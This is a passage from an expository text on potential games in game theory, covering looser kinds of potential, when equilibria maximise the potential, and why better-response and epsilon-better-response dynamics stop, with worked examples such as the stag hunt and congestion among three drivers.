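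With infinitely many players, there may be no single P to maximise. For example, if each person in an endless line earns 1 for every neighbour they match, the natural potential is the number of matching pairs, which can be infinite. In *Graphical potential games* (2014), each player has finitely many neighbours in a network, and his payoff is a sum of local potentials, one for each group of mutually linked players he belongs to. Such a game has a pure equilibrium if each player has finitely many strategies. When the strategies of everyone outside a finite region are fixed, the players inside play an ordinary potential game, which has a pure equilibrium. One can choose larger and larger regions so that each player's equilibrium strategy eventually stops changing. The limiting profile is an equilibrium because each player's payoff depends on only finitely many others.

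### Potentials that track gains less closely

Step 3 of the proof requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone from a profile where P is highest. Several looser kinds of potential also satisfy this. Voorneveld discusses the ordinal ones, and Ui's *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (2006) discusses the two based on best responses.

| Kind of potential | What must hold when the others' strategies are fixed | Is every equilibrium still an equilibrium if everyone receives P? |
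|---|---|---|
| Exact | The mover's gain equals the change in P | Yes |
| Ordinal | The mover gains if and only if P rises | Yes |
| Best-response | The strategies that maximise P are exactly the player's best responses | Yes |
| Generalised ordinal | If the mover gains, P rises | Not always |
| Pseudo-potential | The strategies that maximise P are all best responses | Not always |

In all five cases, a maximiser of P is an equilibrium. The last column matters if one wants to use P to find all the equilibria. In Voorneveld's example, every payoff is zero, so every profile is an equilibrium and every function is a generalised ordinal potential. P can therefore have a single peak, which identifies only one of the equilibria.

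A maximiser is also harder to guarantee with looser potentials. Voorneveld constructed a two-player game on [0, 1] with payoffs xy⁶/(x² + y²)³ and x⁶y/(x² + y²)³, both set to 0 at (0, 0). These payoffs are continuous, and xy/(x² + y²)³ is an ordinal potential, since it equals player 1's payoff divided by y⁵ and player 2's divided by x⁵. When x = y it equals 1/(8x⁴), which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Voorneveld proved that no ordinal potential of this game has a maximum. But an exact potential on compact strategy sets always has a maximum if the payoffs are continuous.

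The game still has an equilibrium at (0, 0), where both players receive 0 and neither can change that alone. More generally, Kukushkin (2010), in *On continuous ordinal potential games*, showed that under certain continuity conditions a pure equilibrium exists whenever successive improvements can't lead players back to where they started, whether or not any potential has a maximum.

The definition can also be relaxed by requiring the change in P to match the mover's gain only to within α. P is then called an α-potential. Hao and Shi (2026), in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, use α-potentials for continuous-time games, where exact potentials are rare because players have different costs and all affect a shared state. If P is within ε of its upper bound at some profile, no switch can raise P by more than ε. No player can therefore gain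 more than α + ε by switching, so the profile is an (α + ε)-equilibrium.

In Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the gains from moving one player at a time from joint cooperation to joint defection are 1 and then 2 if player 1 defects first, and 1 and then 1 if player 2 does. Let P be 0 at joint cooperation, ¾ if only player 1 defects, 1¼ if only player 2 defects, and 2½ if both do. Each change in P is then within ¼ of the mover's gain, so α = ¼. P is highest at joint defection, which must therefore be a ¼-equilibrium and is in fact an exact one.

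For matching pennies, the method gives no useful guarantee. The gains around the four-move path sum to 8 and the changes in P sum to 0, so at least one gain differs from the change in P by 2 or more. The smallest possible α is 2, but every profile is already a 2-equilibrium. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) accordingly treats α as a measure of how far a game is from having an exact potential.

### Equilibria that do not maximise P

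Every maximiser of P is an equilibrium, but the converse is false. By the definition of an exact potential, s is a pure equilibrium if and only if

P(s) ≥ P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ.

At an equilibrium, no player can raise P by changing only his own strategy. In a two-player table of P, an equilibrium is a cell at least as high as every other cell in its row and column. A maximiser is at least as high as every cell in the table, so it is an equilibrium.

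A stag hunt shows the difference. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

| | Payoffs: 2 hunts stag | Payoffs: 2 hunts hare | P: 2 hunts stag | P: 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | −2 | −3 |
| **1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | −3 | 0 |

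Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone loses 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. If the hunters move from hare to stag one at a time, the first to switch loses 3 and the second gains 1, so P falls from 0 to −2. Only the hare equilibrium therefore maximises P, although both hunters prefer the stag one. This does not show whether hunters are more likely to end up at the maximiser.

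An equilibrium can exist even when P has no maximum. Suppose two players choose real numbers x and y, and both receive xy, so P = xy is a potential. At (0, 0), neither player can change the product alone, so this is an equilibrium. But P equals t² at (t, t), which grows without limit as t grows, so P has no maximum. Since t² is positive for every t > 0, however small, (0, 0) isn't a local maximum either. It is the only equilibrium, because if either number isn't zero, the other player can gain without limit.

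### When every equilibrium is a maximiser

For smooth payoffs, the missing condition is concavity. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, studied games with convex strategy sets and a smooth concave potential. In these games, a profile is a pure equilibrium if and only if it maximises P, a statement that Ui (2007), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, derives as follows. Let s be an equilibrium and t any other profile. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

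P(t) ≤ P(s) + Σᵢ ∇ᵢP(s) · (tᵢ − sᵢ),

where ∇ᵢP is the gradient of P with respect to player i's strategy. Each term of the sum is the slope of P when player i alone starts to move towards tᵢ. At an equilibrium none of these slopes is positive, so P(t) ≤ P(s).

Both conditions are needed. The potential xy is smooth but not concave. For a potential that is concave but not smooth, consider a game where two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and both receive the smaller of the two, so that this shared payoff is the potential P. Every profile where they choose the same number is an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the smaller number alone, but P is highest only at (1, 1). The proof fails here because P has a kink along the diagonal, so its slope when both players move is not the sum of its slopes when each moves alone. The coordination games in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination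 Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) also have a concave potential, but their equilibria and maximisers need not coincide unless the players' collective utility is differentiable.

If P is strictly concave, it has at most one maximiser, so there is at most one pure equilibrium. The potential of the two competing firms is strictly concave, so the profile where each produces 4 is their only pure equilibrium. Neyman's theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player his part, and nobody gains by disobeying. If the payoffs are bounded and P is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium mixes only maximisers of P. So a mediator can't get the two firms to restrict output.

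Ui showed that such uniqueness doesn't require a potential. It is enough that the strategy sets are compact and convex, the payoffs are smooth, and for any two different profiles x and y

Σᵢ (∇ᵢuᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

In a smooth potential game this is the same as strict concavity of P. It also holds for some games without an exact potential, such as two firms with payoffs q₁(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) and q₂(12 − 2q₂ − 2q₁) and limited capacity.

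A recent application concerns averaging. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, consider players who each report a number, knowing that the outcome will be a weighted average of the reports. Each player has a target and loses the squared distance between the outcome and his target. With weights wᵢ, reports xᵢ, targets tᵢ and outcome x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the potential is

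P = −x̂² + 2 Σᵢ wᵢtᵢxᵢ.

The potential P is smooth and concave, so the equilibria are exactly its maximisers. If a player's report lies strictly inside the permitted range, the slope of P in his report, 2wᵢ(tᵢ − x̂), must be zero, so the outcome must equal his target. If all the targets differ, at most one player can report a value strictly inside the range, and the others must report an endpoint. Suppose two players report numbers from 0 to 10, the outcome is the plain average, and their targets are 4 and 7. They report 0 and 10, and the outcome is 5, which is neither player's target. If their targets are 6 and 8, they report 2 and 10, and the outcome is 6, the first player's target.

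When strategies are whole numbers, concavity in the usual sense isn't enough. Ui takes the strictly concave function

v(x₁, x₂) = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2

as both players' payoff. If each player chooses from the interval [0, 1], the only equilibrium is (7/18, 4/9). If each must choose 0 or 1, v is 0 at (0, 0), −½ at (0, 1), −⅔ at (1, 0) and −⅙ at (1, 1). Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are now equilibria, and (1, 1) doesn't maximise v.

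Ui's discrete substitute is the larger midpoint property. Call two profiles neighbours if they differ only in one player's number, and by exactly 1. Take any two profiles that are two such steps apart, and let M be the highest value of P among their common neighbours. The property requires M to be greater than the lower of P's values at the two profiles or, if those values are equal, at least as high as both. When P has this property, every equilibrium maximises P.

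The proof starts at an equilibrium x and follows a shortest route to any other profile y, choosing the profile with the highest P at each step. The first step doesn't raise P, because x is an equilibrium. If one step didn't raise P but the next did, the profile between them would be a midpoint where P is no higher than at either end and lower than at one or more of them, which the property rules out. So P never rises along the route, and P(x) ≥ P(y). *Discrete Convex Analysis* (2022) describes the general principle that equilibria and maximisers coincide when every local maximum is global.

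The stag hunt fails Ui's test, since both midpoints between stag-stag and hare-hare have P = −3, below the values of −2 and 0 at those two profiles. The Prisoner's Dilemma passes it. The three drivers fail it, even though all their equilibria maximise P. When two profiles each have two drivers on road A but differ in who is on B, P is −5 at both, while the midpoints have P = −7 and −6. So passing the test is not necessary for all equilibria to maximise P, though it is sufficient.

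### Comparison with Nash's theorem

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. A finite game with an exact potential P always has one. Under mixed strategies, the expected value of P is an average over pure profiles, so it can't exceed the largest value of P on those profiles. There is therefore always a pure profile among the maximisers.

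Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and every finite potential game has a pure one. Norde and Tijs observe that in both cases even approximate equilibria can fail to exist once two players have infinitely many strategies. Their example for mixed strategies is Wald's game, in which two players each name a natural number and the one with the smaller number pays the other a dollar.

The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives conditions for a pure equilibrium without requiring a potential. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) states it for convex, compact strategy sets and payoffs that are continuous and quasiconcave in each player's own strategy. Quasiconcave means that the payoff never falls and then rises again as the player moves in one direction. A potential makes convexity and quasiconcavity unnecessary.

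Suppose each of the two firms can make at most 12 units and must pay a fixed cost of 20 if it produces anything. If its rival is idle, a firm earns 0 at zero output, loses almost 20 at a very small output and earns 16 at an output of 6. Its payoff jumps down and then climbs, so the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem doesn't apply. The new potential is the old one minus 20 for each firm that produces. It is 0 if neither firm produces, at most 16 if one does and at most 48 − 40 = 8 if both do, so it is highest when one firm makes 6 units and the other makes none. That is an equilibrium, since the idle firm could earn at most 9 by entering, before paying the fixed cost of 20.

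## Why do better responses always stop at an equilibrium?

Players don't search for the profile where P is highest. They look at their own payoffs, and a player who can do better by switching may switch. The better-response process turns this into a procedure:

1. Start at any strategy profile.
2. If no player has a better response, stop.
3. Otherwise, let one player who has a better response switch to it, and return to step 2.

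The procedure does not specify which player moves when several could, or which better response that player picks. Any sequence of profiles it can produce is an improvement path, and a game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path is finite. Serna (2026), in *Games with pure equilibria*, writes a best-response version as a short program and compares it to local search, in which a computer keeps making small improvements to a solution until it finds no more.

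Every finite game with an exact potential P has the finite improvement property: if players switch strategies one at a time, and each switch strictly raises the mover's payoff, the sequence of switches must end. Each switch raises P by the amount the mover gains, so the sequence never returns to an earlier profile. Since there are only finitely many profiles, it must end, and it can end only where no player has a better response, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

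This is a second proof that every finite exact potential game has a pure equilibrium, and it gives a way to find one. The equilibrium need not maximise P, since two hunters who both start on stag stay there.

### The three drivers again

Suppose all three drivers start on road B. One of them moves to A and a second follows, which raises P from −12 to −7 and then to −5. The resulting profile is an equilibrium, so the process stops after two moves.

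The improvement graph shows every such path at once. It has a point for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player gains by making that switch. In the table below, ABB means that driver 1 is on A and the other two are on B.

| Profile | P | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | −12 | ABB, BAB, BBA |
| ABB | −7 | AAB, ABA |
| BAB | −7 | AAB, BAA |
| BBA | −7 | ABA, BAA |
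| AAA | −6 | AAB, ABA, BAA |
| AAB, ABA, BAA | −5 | none |

In the improvement graph, an arrow leaves a profile exactly when some player has a better response there, so the pure equilibria are the profiles with no outgoing arrows, called sinks. All twelve arrows here point to a higher value of P, so no path along them can return to its starting profile. In matching pennies, the four arrows form a cycle and there is no sink.

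### What the mover has to know

A mover needs to know his own payoff function and what the others are playing now. For a driver, the number of cars on each road is enough information about the others' choices. He doesn't need to know P, the other drivers' payoffs or how the traffic got that way.

Players also don't look ahead. The first driver to leave road B gets a payoff of −1 on A, which falls to −2 when the second driver joins him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both suspects start out silent, each gains by confessing when his turn comes, but both end up worse off than when they started. The proof covers these cases too, because it uses only the change in each mover's payoff from his own move, not the effects of later moves.

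Better-response dynamics are uncoupled, meaning that no player's changes depend on the other players' payoff functions. Such limited knowledge is usually not enough to guarantee reaching an equilibrium. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their result concerns rules that adjust strategies continuously, whereas here players switch one at a time. Better responses reach an equilibrium in exact potential games because any move that helps the mover raises the same function P.

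### Better responses and best responses

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) distinguishes better-response dynamics from best-response dynamics, in which the moving player always picks a best response. If players move only when they strictly gain, every best-response path is also an improvement path, so the finite improvement property guarantees that best-response dynamics also stop.

Sen's game with three firms shows the difference between a best response and a better response. If nobody is producing, firm 3 earns 5 from one unit and 8 from two. Two units is its best response, but one unit is also a better response, and from there the firm can still gain by adding the second. The firms reach the same equilibrium either way, in three moves if they all best-respond and in four if firm 3 adds one unit at a time.

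Outside potential games, best-response dynamics may be guaranteed to stop even when better-response dynamics can cycle forever. Suppose each player in matching pennies can also keep his coin in his pocket and collect 2 whatever the other does. Showing a coin never pays more than 1, so pocketing it is always the best response, and the game reaches its equilibrium after at most two best-response moves. But a player who is losing 1 can also improve by turning his coin over, and if the players only ever improve this way, they cycle through the four original profiles forever. The game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile some improvement path leads to an equilibrium, but not every improvement path does.

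### How much potential does the proof need?

The proof uses only the fact that P rises whenever a mover gains, not the size of the rise. So it also works for the ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials of the previous section, and for weighted potentials, which come between exact and ordinal potentials. In the table, each kind is a special case of the next.

| Kind of potential | Condition when one player switches alone | A game with this kind but none stricter |
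|---|---|---|
| Exact | His gain equals the change in P | The Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Weighted | His gain equals wᵢ times the change in P, for a fixed wᵢ > 0 | Jobs of sizes 1 and 3 on two machines |
| Ordinal | He gains if and only if P rises | Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Generalised ordinal | If he gains, P rises | Monderer and Shapley's two-by-two game |

Weighted potentials arise when players differ in size. In an example from Roth (2025), in *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?*, each player has a job to run on one of several identical machines, and his cost is the load of the machine he chooses, meaning the total size of the jobs on it. Let P be minus half the sum of the squared loads. If a player moves a job of size w from a machine with load L to one with load M, his cost goes from L to M + w, and P changes by

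½[L² + M² − (L − w)² − (M + w)²] = w(L − M − w).

When a player with a job of size w moves, P changes by w times his gain, so his weight is 1/w. If jobs of sizes 1 and 3 share a machine, P is −8, and it rises to −5 if either player moves to an empty machine. The player with the small job gains 3 by moving, and the player with the large job gains 1. The game therefore has no exact potential, for the same reason as the game of the two drivers who lose 1 and 3 by sharing a road. Dividing each player's payoff by his weight only changes its units, and it makes P an exact potential.

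Ordinal potentials allow payoffs to be stretched in more complicated ways. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, study games in which players of several types choose among actions and care about the mix of types choosing the same action. In one such game, bakers and millers choose where to work. A baker wants as many millers per baker as possible at his location, and a miller wants as many bakers per miller as possible. Earlier researchers had proved that pure equilibria exist in a version of this game but had left open whether it has a potential.

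The game of bakers and millers has a potential, P. For each location, count the ways of choosing which of the people there are the bakers, and let P be the logarithm of the product of these counts. Suppose location v has 5 bakers and 7 millers, and location w has 3 of each. The counts are 792 and 20, and their product is 15,840. If a baker moves from w to v, the ratio of millers to bakers where he works improves from 1 to 7/6. The counts become 1,716 and 10, and their product rises to 17,160, which is 13/12 times as large. The number of people per baker where he works also rises by a factor of 13/12, from 2 to 13/6.

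This holds in general, so P is an exact potential if each player's payoff is the logarithm of the number of people at his location divided by the number of his own type there. Taking logarithms doesn't change which moves are improvements, so P is an ordinal potential of the original game. The original game doesn't always have an exact potential. For example, suppose there are two bakers and one miller, and one baker stays at v. If the miller moves from v to w, the other baker's gain from making the same move goes up by 3/2. If that baker moves from v to w instead, the miller's gain from making the same move goes up by 2, whereas an exact potential would make the two increases equal.

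### The finite improvement property and potentials

Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has the finite improvement property if and only if it has a generalised ordinal potential. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof.

If the potential P rises with every improvement, no improvement path can visit the same strategy profile twice, so in a finite game every path ends.

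For the second half, suppose every improvement path ends. Then no path returns to a profile, since the players could otherwise repeat the loop forever. Each path therefore visits each profile at most once, and among the paths that start at a given profile s there is a longest one. Define

P(s) = −(the number of moves on the longest improvement path that starts at s).

If a better response leads from s to t, then putting s in front of a longest improvement path from t gives an improvement path from s that is one move longer, so P(s) ≤ P(t) − 1. P therefore rises with every improvement, which makes it a generalised ordinal potential. It is 0 exactly at the equilibria.

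*Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) instead defines P(s) as the number of improvement paths that end at s, including the path that consists of s alone. If a better response leads from s to t, every path that ends at s can be extended to t, and t also has its own one-profile path, so P(t) is larger than P(s). For the three drivers, the two constructions compare with the exact potential as follows.

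| Drivers on A | Exact potential | Minus the longest path from here | Number of paths that end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −7 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −6 | −1 | 1 |

All three columns rise along every arrow of the improvement graph. They order some pairs of profiles differently where no arrow connects the pair, such as all drivers on A and only one driver on A.

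Neither construction helps much in showing that a new game has the finite improvement property, because both require knowing that all the paths end before measuring or counting them. The theorem is useful because it guarantees that if improvements always stop in a finite game, some potential exists that proves it. Roth therefore describes the technique of proving this with a potential as "without loss of generality."

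Sometimes it is easier to prove directly that there is no loop. Milchtaich credits Kukushkin with a theorem that finite games have the finite improvement property if players move in turn, everyone sees all earlier moves and each player has only one point at which he may have to decide. A player's strategy is his choice at that point. Suppose there were a loop. Among the players who change strategy on it, pick one such that nobody who decides after him changes. His change can affect his payoff only if play reaches him, and then his payoff depends only on his own choice, because the later players' strategies are fixed. Each switch therefore gives him a higher payoff than his previous choice did, so he can never return to the choice he started with, as a loop would require.

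In infinite games, only part of the theorem holds. Voorneveld shows that a generalised ordinal potential still rules out loops, but a path can go on forever without looping, for example if the gains keep shrinking.

### A game with the property but no ordinal potential

Monderer and Shapley give this two-by-two game:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
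| **Player 1: Down** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (Up, Left), player 1 gains 1 by switching to Down. Player 2 then gains 1 by switching to Right, and player 1 gains 2 by returning to Up. The process stops at (Up, Right), because player 2 gets 0 whether they play Left or Right. These are the only improving moves in the game, so every improvement path ends at (Up, Right), and the game has a generalised ordinal potential. The longest-path construction gives the four outcomes potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0, in the order the path visits them.

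An ordinal potential would have to rise three times between (Up, Left) and (Up, Right). It would also have to be equal at those two profiles, because player 2 neither gains nor loses by switching between them. No function can do both. Serna's slides state that a game has an ordinal potential if and only if its best-response graph has no cycles, and this game is a counterexample. (Roth uses "ordinal" for the one-way condition, under which the theorem is correct.)

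The difference matters if players sometimes switch between options that give them the same payoff. Suppose the players are at (Up, Right) and player 2 switches to Left, which leaves his payoff unchanged. Player 1 can now gain by going Down, and the sequence repeats. A single tie is therefore enough to keep the players moving forever, with three strict gains in each cycle. In a finite game with an ordinal potential, players may still switch forever between equally good options, but they can make only finitely many strict gains, because P stays the same during those switches and rises whenever somebody gains.

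Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, show that a game with countably many profiles has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle, which is a closed path on which no mover loses and at least one gains. Similarly, *Ordinal Games* shows that a game has a best-response potential if and only if it has no best-response cycle. In such a cycle, according to Milchtaich, every move is to a best response and at least one move is an improvement.

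### What exactness adds

If a generalised ordinal potential is enough for improvements to stop, one may wonder why exact potentials matter here at all. One reason is that they measure the moves in units of payoff. Squaring a positive potential or taking its exponential leaves the ordinal kinds intact, so the height of an ordinal potential says nothing about how much anybody gains. With an exact potential, the movers' gains along a path add up to the difference in P between its ends. If every gain is at least δ, a path from s has at most

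(max P − P(s)) / δ

moves. The drivers' payoffs are whole numbers, so δ = 1, and a path from all on B has at most −5 − (−12) = 7 moves. The true number is 2, so the bound is loose, but it takes only the range of P and the smallest gain to compute, with no need to draw the graph. Other potentials can give such bounds when their rises are known. Alimi and colleagues use theirs to show that n players of q types make at most on the order of n³ log q moves.

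If players use mixed strategies and randomise independently, the expected value of P is an exact potential for their expected payoffs. This is because uᵢ = P + Wᵢ, and the expected value of Wᵢ depends only on how the other players randomise, so it cancels when only player i's probabilities change. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the result to Monderer and Shapley and proves a version for games with constraints on the players' choices. The same argument works for weighted potentials, with wᵢP in place of P. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) concludes that a game with a weighted potential has the same best responses, even in mixed strategies, as a game in which all players have identical payoffs.

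When players randomize, the expected value of an ordinal potential can fall even though a player gains by switching. In the stag hunt, let Q be 10 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Q is an ordinal potential because it rises whenever a hunter gains by switching alone and falls whenever he loses. Suppose one hunter tosses a coin to decide. The other expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he gains 1 by switching from stag to hare, but the expected value of Q falls from 5 to ½. The expected value of the exact potential rises by 1, from −2½ to −1½, matching his gain.

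## What changes when players move only for gains larger than ε?

The bound of (max P − P(s))/δ moves in the previous section requires every gain to be at least δ. A finite game always has such a δ, the smallest of its finitely many possible gains. When a player has infinitely many strategies, gains can be arbitrarily small, and an improvement path can go on forever. A simple remedy is to let players move only when they gain more than a fixed amount ε.

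### Improving forever

Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives −x. His payoff is an exact potential, and the only equilibrium is x = 0. He starts at 1 and moves to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, each time halving his distance from 1/2. Every move is a better response, with gains of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The path never ends and stays above 1/2, so he could always gain more than 1/2 by moving to 0.

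The gains along a path add up to the rise in P. If P has an upper bound, the gains on an infinite path therefore have a finite sum and shrink towards zero. Players may still have larger gains available. The player above, for example, makes ever smaller gains while a gain of at least 1/2 is always available.

A player acting alone can reach his optimum with one best response, but several players who take turns making best responses may never reach an equilibrium. For the two firms with profits q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), the best response to a rival that produces q is 6 − q/2. If both firms start at zero and take turns, they choose 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on. Their outputs approach the equilibrium of 4 each but never reach it.

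Best responses can even go on forever without approaching an equilibrium. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015), a survey of methods that optimise a function one variable at a time, describes an example by Powell. Here is a version of it as a game. Three players choose numbers x, y and z from [−2, 2], and all three receive

P = xy + yz + zx − p(x) − p(y) − p(z),

where p(x) is (|x| − 1)² if |x| is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. If the other two players' numbers add up to m, which isn't zero, a player's best response has the same sign as m and size 1 + |m|/2, or 2 if that is smaller. Let the players best-respond in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on, from (−1.08, 1.04, −1.02).

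| Move | Profile after the move | Mover's gain | Largest gain now available to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1.08, 1.04, −1.02) | | 5.39 (player 2) |
| Player 1 | (1.01, 1.04, −1.02) | 0.048 | 5.19 (player 3) |
| Player 2 | (1.01, −1.005, −1.02) | 0.022 | 5.10 (player 1) |
| Player 3 | (1.01, −1.005, 1.0025) | 0.011 | 5.05 (player 2) |
| Player 1 | (−1.00125, −1.005, 1.0025) | 0.005 | 5.02 (player 3) |

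The pattern of signs repeats every six moves, and the profiles approach six corners of a cube, where P is −1. But P is 9 if all three players choose 2 or all choose −2. At every stage some player could gain about 5 by moving immediately. By the time his turn comes, the other two players' numbers almost cancel, so he gains almost nothing.

According to the survey, Powell showed that small perturbations destroy the cycle in this example. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) describes another way to prevent the cycle, which is to accept only steps that improve the function by enough. The steps then shrink to zero, so the path can't keep jumping from corner to corner.

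### The ε-better-response process

For a fixed ε > 0, an ε-move is a unilateral deviation that gains the mover more than ε. In the ε-better-response process, players make only ε-moves, one player at a time, until nobody has one. The process can stop only at an ε-equilibrium, which is by definition a profile without ε-moves.

It must stop if P has an upper bound. Each ε-move raises P by the mover's gain, which is more than ε. After k moves from a profile s, P is therefore more than kε above P(s). Writing sup P for the least upper bound of P, we get

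k < (sup P − P(s)) / ε.

If P(s) equals sup P, no ε-moves are possible from s. For every ε > 0, every path of ε-moves ends. Monderer and Shapley call this the approximate finite improvement property. It gives another proof that exact potential games with bounded payoffs have ε-equilibria. With a weighted potential, an ε-move by player i raises P by more than ε/wᵢ, so the same argument works if we multiply the bound on the number of moves by the largest weight.

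The threshold also makes the process stop in Powell's example. Let ε = 1 and start from the same profile. Only player 2 can gain more than 1, so he moves to −2 and gains 5.39. If player 1 goes next, he gains 1.78 by moving to −2, and player 3 then gains 2.92 by also moving to −2. The process stops there, with P at 9.

If P has an upper bound, every path of ε-moves ends, even if P has no lower bound. In Voorneveld's one-player game with payoff −1/x for positive x, sup P is 0, so a player who starts at x makes fewer than 1/(xε) moves. No single bound covers all starting points, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. If P has no upper bound, the process may never stop, as in the earlier game where two players name whole numbers i and j and receive i − j and j − i.

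### A bound that depends only on n and ε

Suppose there are n players and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. No switch can then change P by more than 1, and n switches are enough to get from any profile to any other. P therefore varies by at most n over the whole game, and the process makes fewer than

n / ε

moves. With 10 players and ε = 0.05, that is fewer than 200 moves. Doubling the number of players or halving ε doubles the bound.

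The number of strategies doesn't appear in the bound. If each of the 10 players has 100 strategies, there are 10²⁰ profiles. The threshold rules out a path through all of them, which the proof of the finite improvement property doesn't do by itself, because it shows only that a path never visits the same profile twice.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Suppose each of n players chooses a number from [0, 1] and receives it as his payoff, so that P is the sum of the numbers and ranges from 0 to n. With ε = 0.05, a player who starts at 0 and moves up in steps just over 0.05 can make 19 moves, since 20 would take him past 1. Ten players can make 190 moves, and the bound allows at most 199.

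In other games the process can be much faster, especially when players best-respond. For the two firms, P is 0 when neither produces and has a maximum of 48, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is 4,800 moves. If the firms take turns best-responding, starting from zero output, their gains are 36, 9, 2.25, 0.56, 0.14 and 0.035. The next gain would be 0.009, so they stop after six moves, at outputs of 4.125 and 3.9375. If each mover instead chose a strategy that gained barely more than 0.01, the firms would make nearly 4,800 moves.

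ε is an absolute amount, so whether 0.05 is large or small depends on the range of payoffs. If payoffs lie between a and b, the bound is n(b − a)/ε. Chien and Sinclair's *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* instead uses relative thresholds, under which a player moves only if doing so cuts his cost by a certain percentage. The n(b − a)/ε bound limits the number of moves, not turns, so if players take turns at random, many turns may go to players who have no ε-move.

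### How close to an equilibrium do the players stop?

When the process stops, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies alone, and this is sometimes the only guarantee. The example with three drivers shows what happens as the threshold rises.

| Threshold ε | Numbers of drivers on A at which the process can stop | Largest gain still available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2 | 0 |
| At least 1 but below 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
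| At least 2 but below 5 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 5 or more | any | 5 |

With ε = 1.5, drivers who all start on A stay there, although each could save 1 by moving to B. No other starting point leads to this outcome, because no driver gains by joining two others on A. With ε = 2, the threshold also affects drivers who all start on B. The first to move to A saves 5, but a second would save exactly 2, which does not exceed ε. The process stops with one driver on A paying 1 and two on B paying 4, whereas at the equilibrium all three pay 2.

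With ε below 1, the drivers stop only at exact equilibria. The same is true in any finite game if ε is below the smallest possible gain.

When payoffs are nearly flat, an ε-equilibrium can be as far from the exact equilibrium as the strategy space allows. Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives εx/2. The only equilibrium is x = 1. But the player can never gain more than ε/2 by moving, so every x is an ε-equilibrium, and a player who starts at 0 stays there.

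The payoff in that example depends on ε. If we fix the game first and then lower ε, the ε-equilibria do close in on equilibria, as long as the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous. To see this, take a sequence of εₖ-equilibria sᵏ with εₖ shrinking to zero. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a profile s. For every player i and strategy tᵢ,

uᵢ(tᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵏ) ≤ εₖ.

In the limit, the left side becomes player i's gain from switching to tᵢ at s and the right side becomes zero, so s is an equilibrium.

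How small ε has to be depends on how flat the payoffs are near their peaks. For the two firms, a firm whose output is a distance d from its best response earns d² less than it could, so at an ε-equilibrium each firm is within √ε of its best response. It follows that each output is within 2√ε of 4. With ε = 0.01, the outputs can be 4.2 and 3.8. Guaranteeing outputs ten times closer to 4 requires an ε a hundred times smaller, which makes the bound on the number of moves a hundred times larger.

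### When P matches the gains only roughly

A threshold also helps when a game has no exact potential. Suppose P is an α-potential, so that the mover's gain and the change in P never differ by more than α. We saw earlier that a maximiser of P is then an α-equilibrium. Now let the players make ε-moves with ε larger than α. Each move gains more than ε, so P rises by more than ε − α, and the process stops at an ε-equilibrium after fewer than

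(sup P − P(s)) / (ε − α)

moves. With α = 0 this is the earlier bound. A threshold only just above α gives the best guarantee about where the players stop but the worst guarantee about when. With ε = 2α, they make fewer than (sup P − P(s))/α moves.

In general, a threshold below α does not guarantee that play stops. In matching pennies, the smallest possible α is 2 and every improvement gains exactly 2, so the players cycle forever if the threshold is below 2 and never move if it is 2.

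*Asymmetric Network Games* proves the result for best responses when each player chooses a number from a closed interval and payoffs are smooth. It also gives a formula for α. If no interval is longer than L, there is an α-potential with

α = (L²/2) · max Σⱼ |∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ − ∂²uⱼ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ|,

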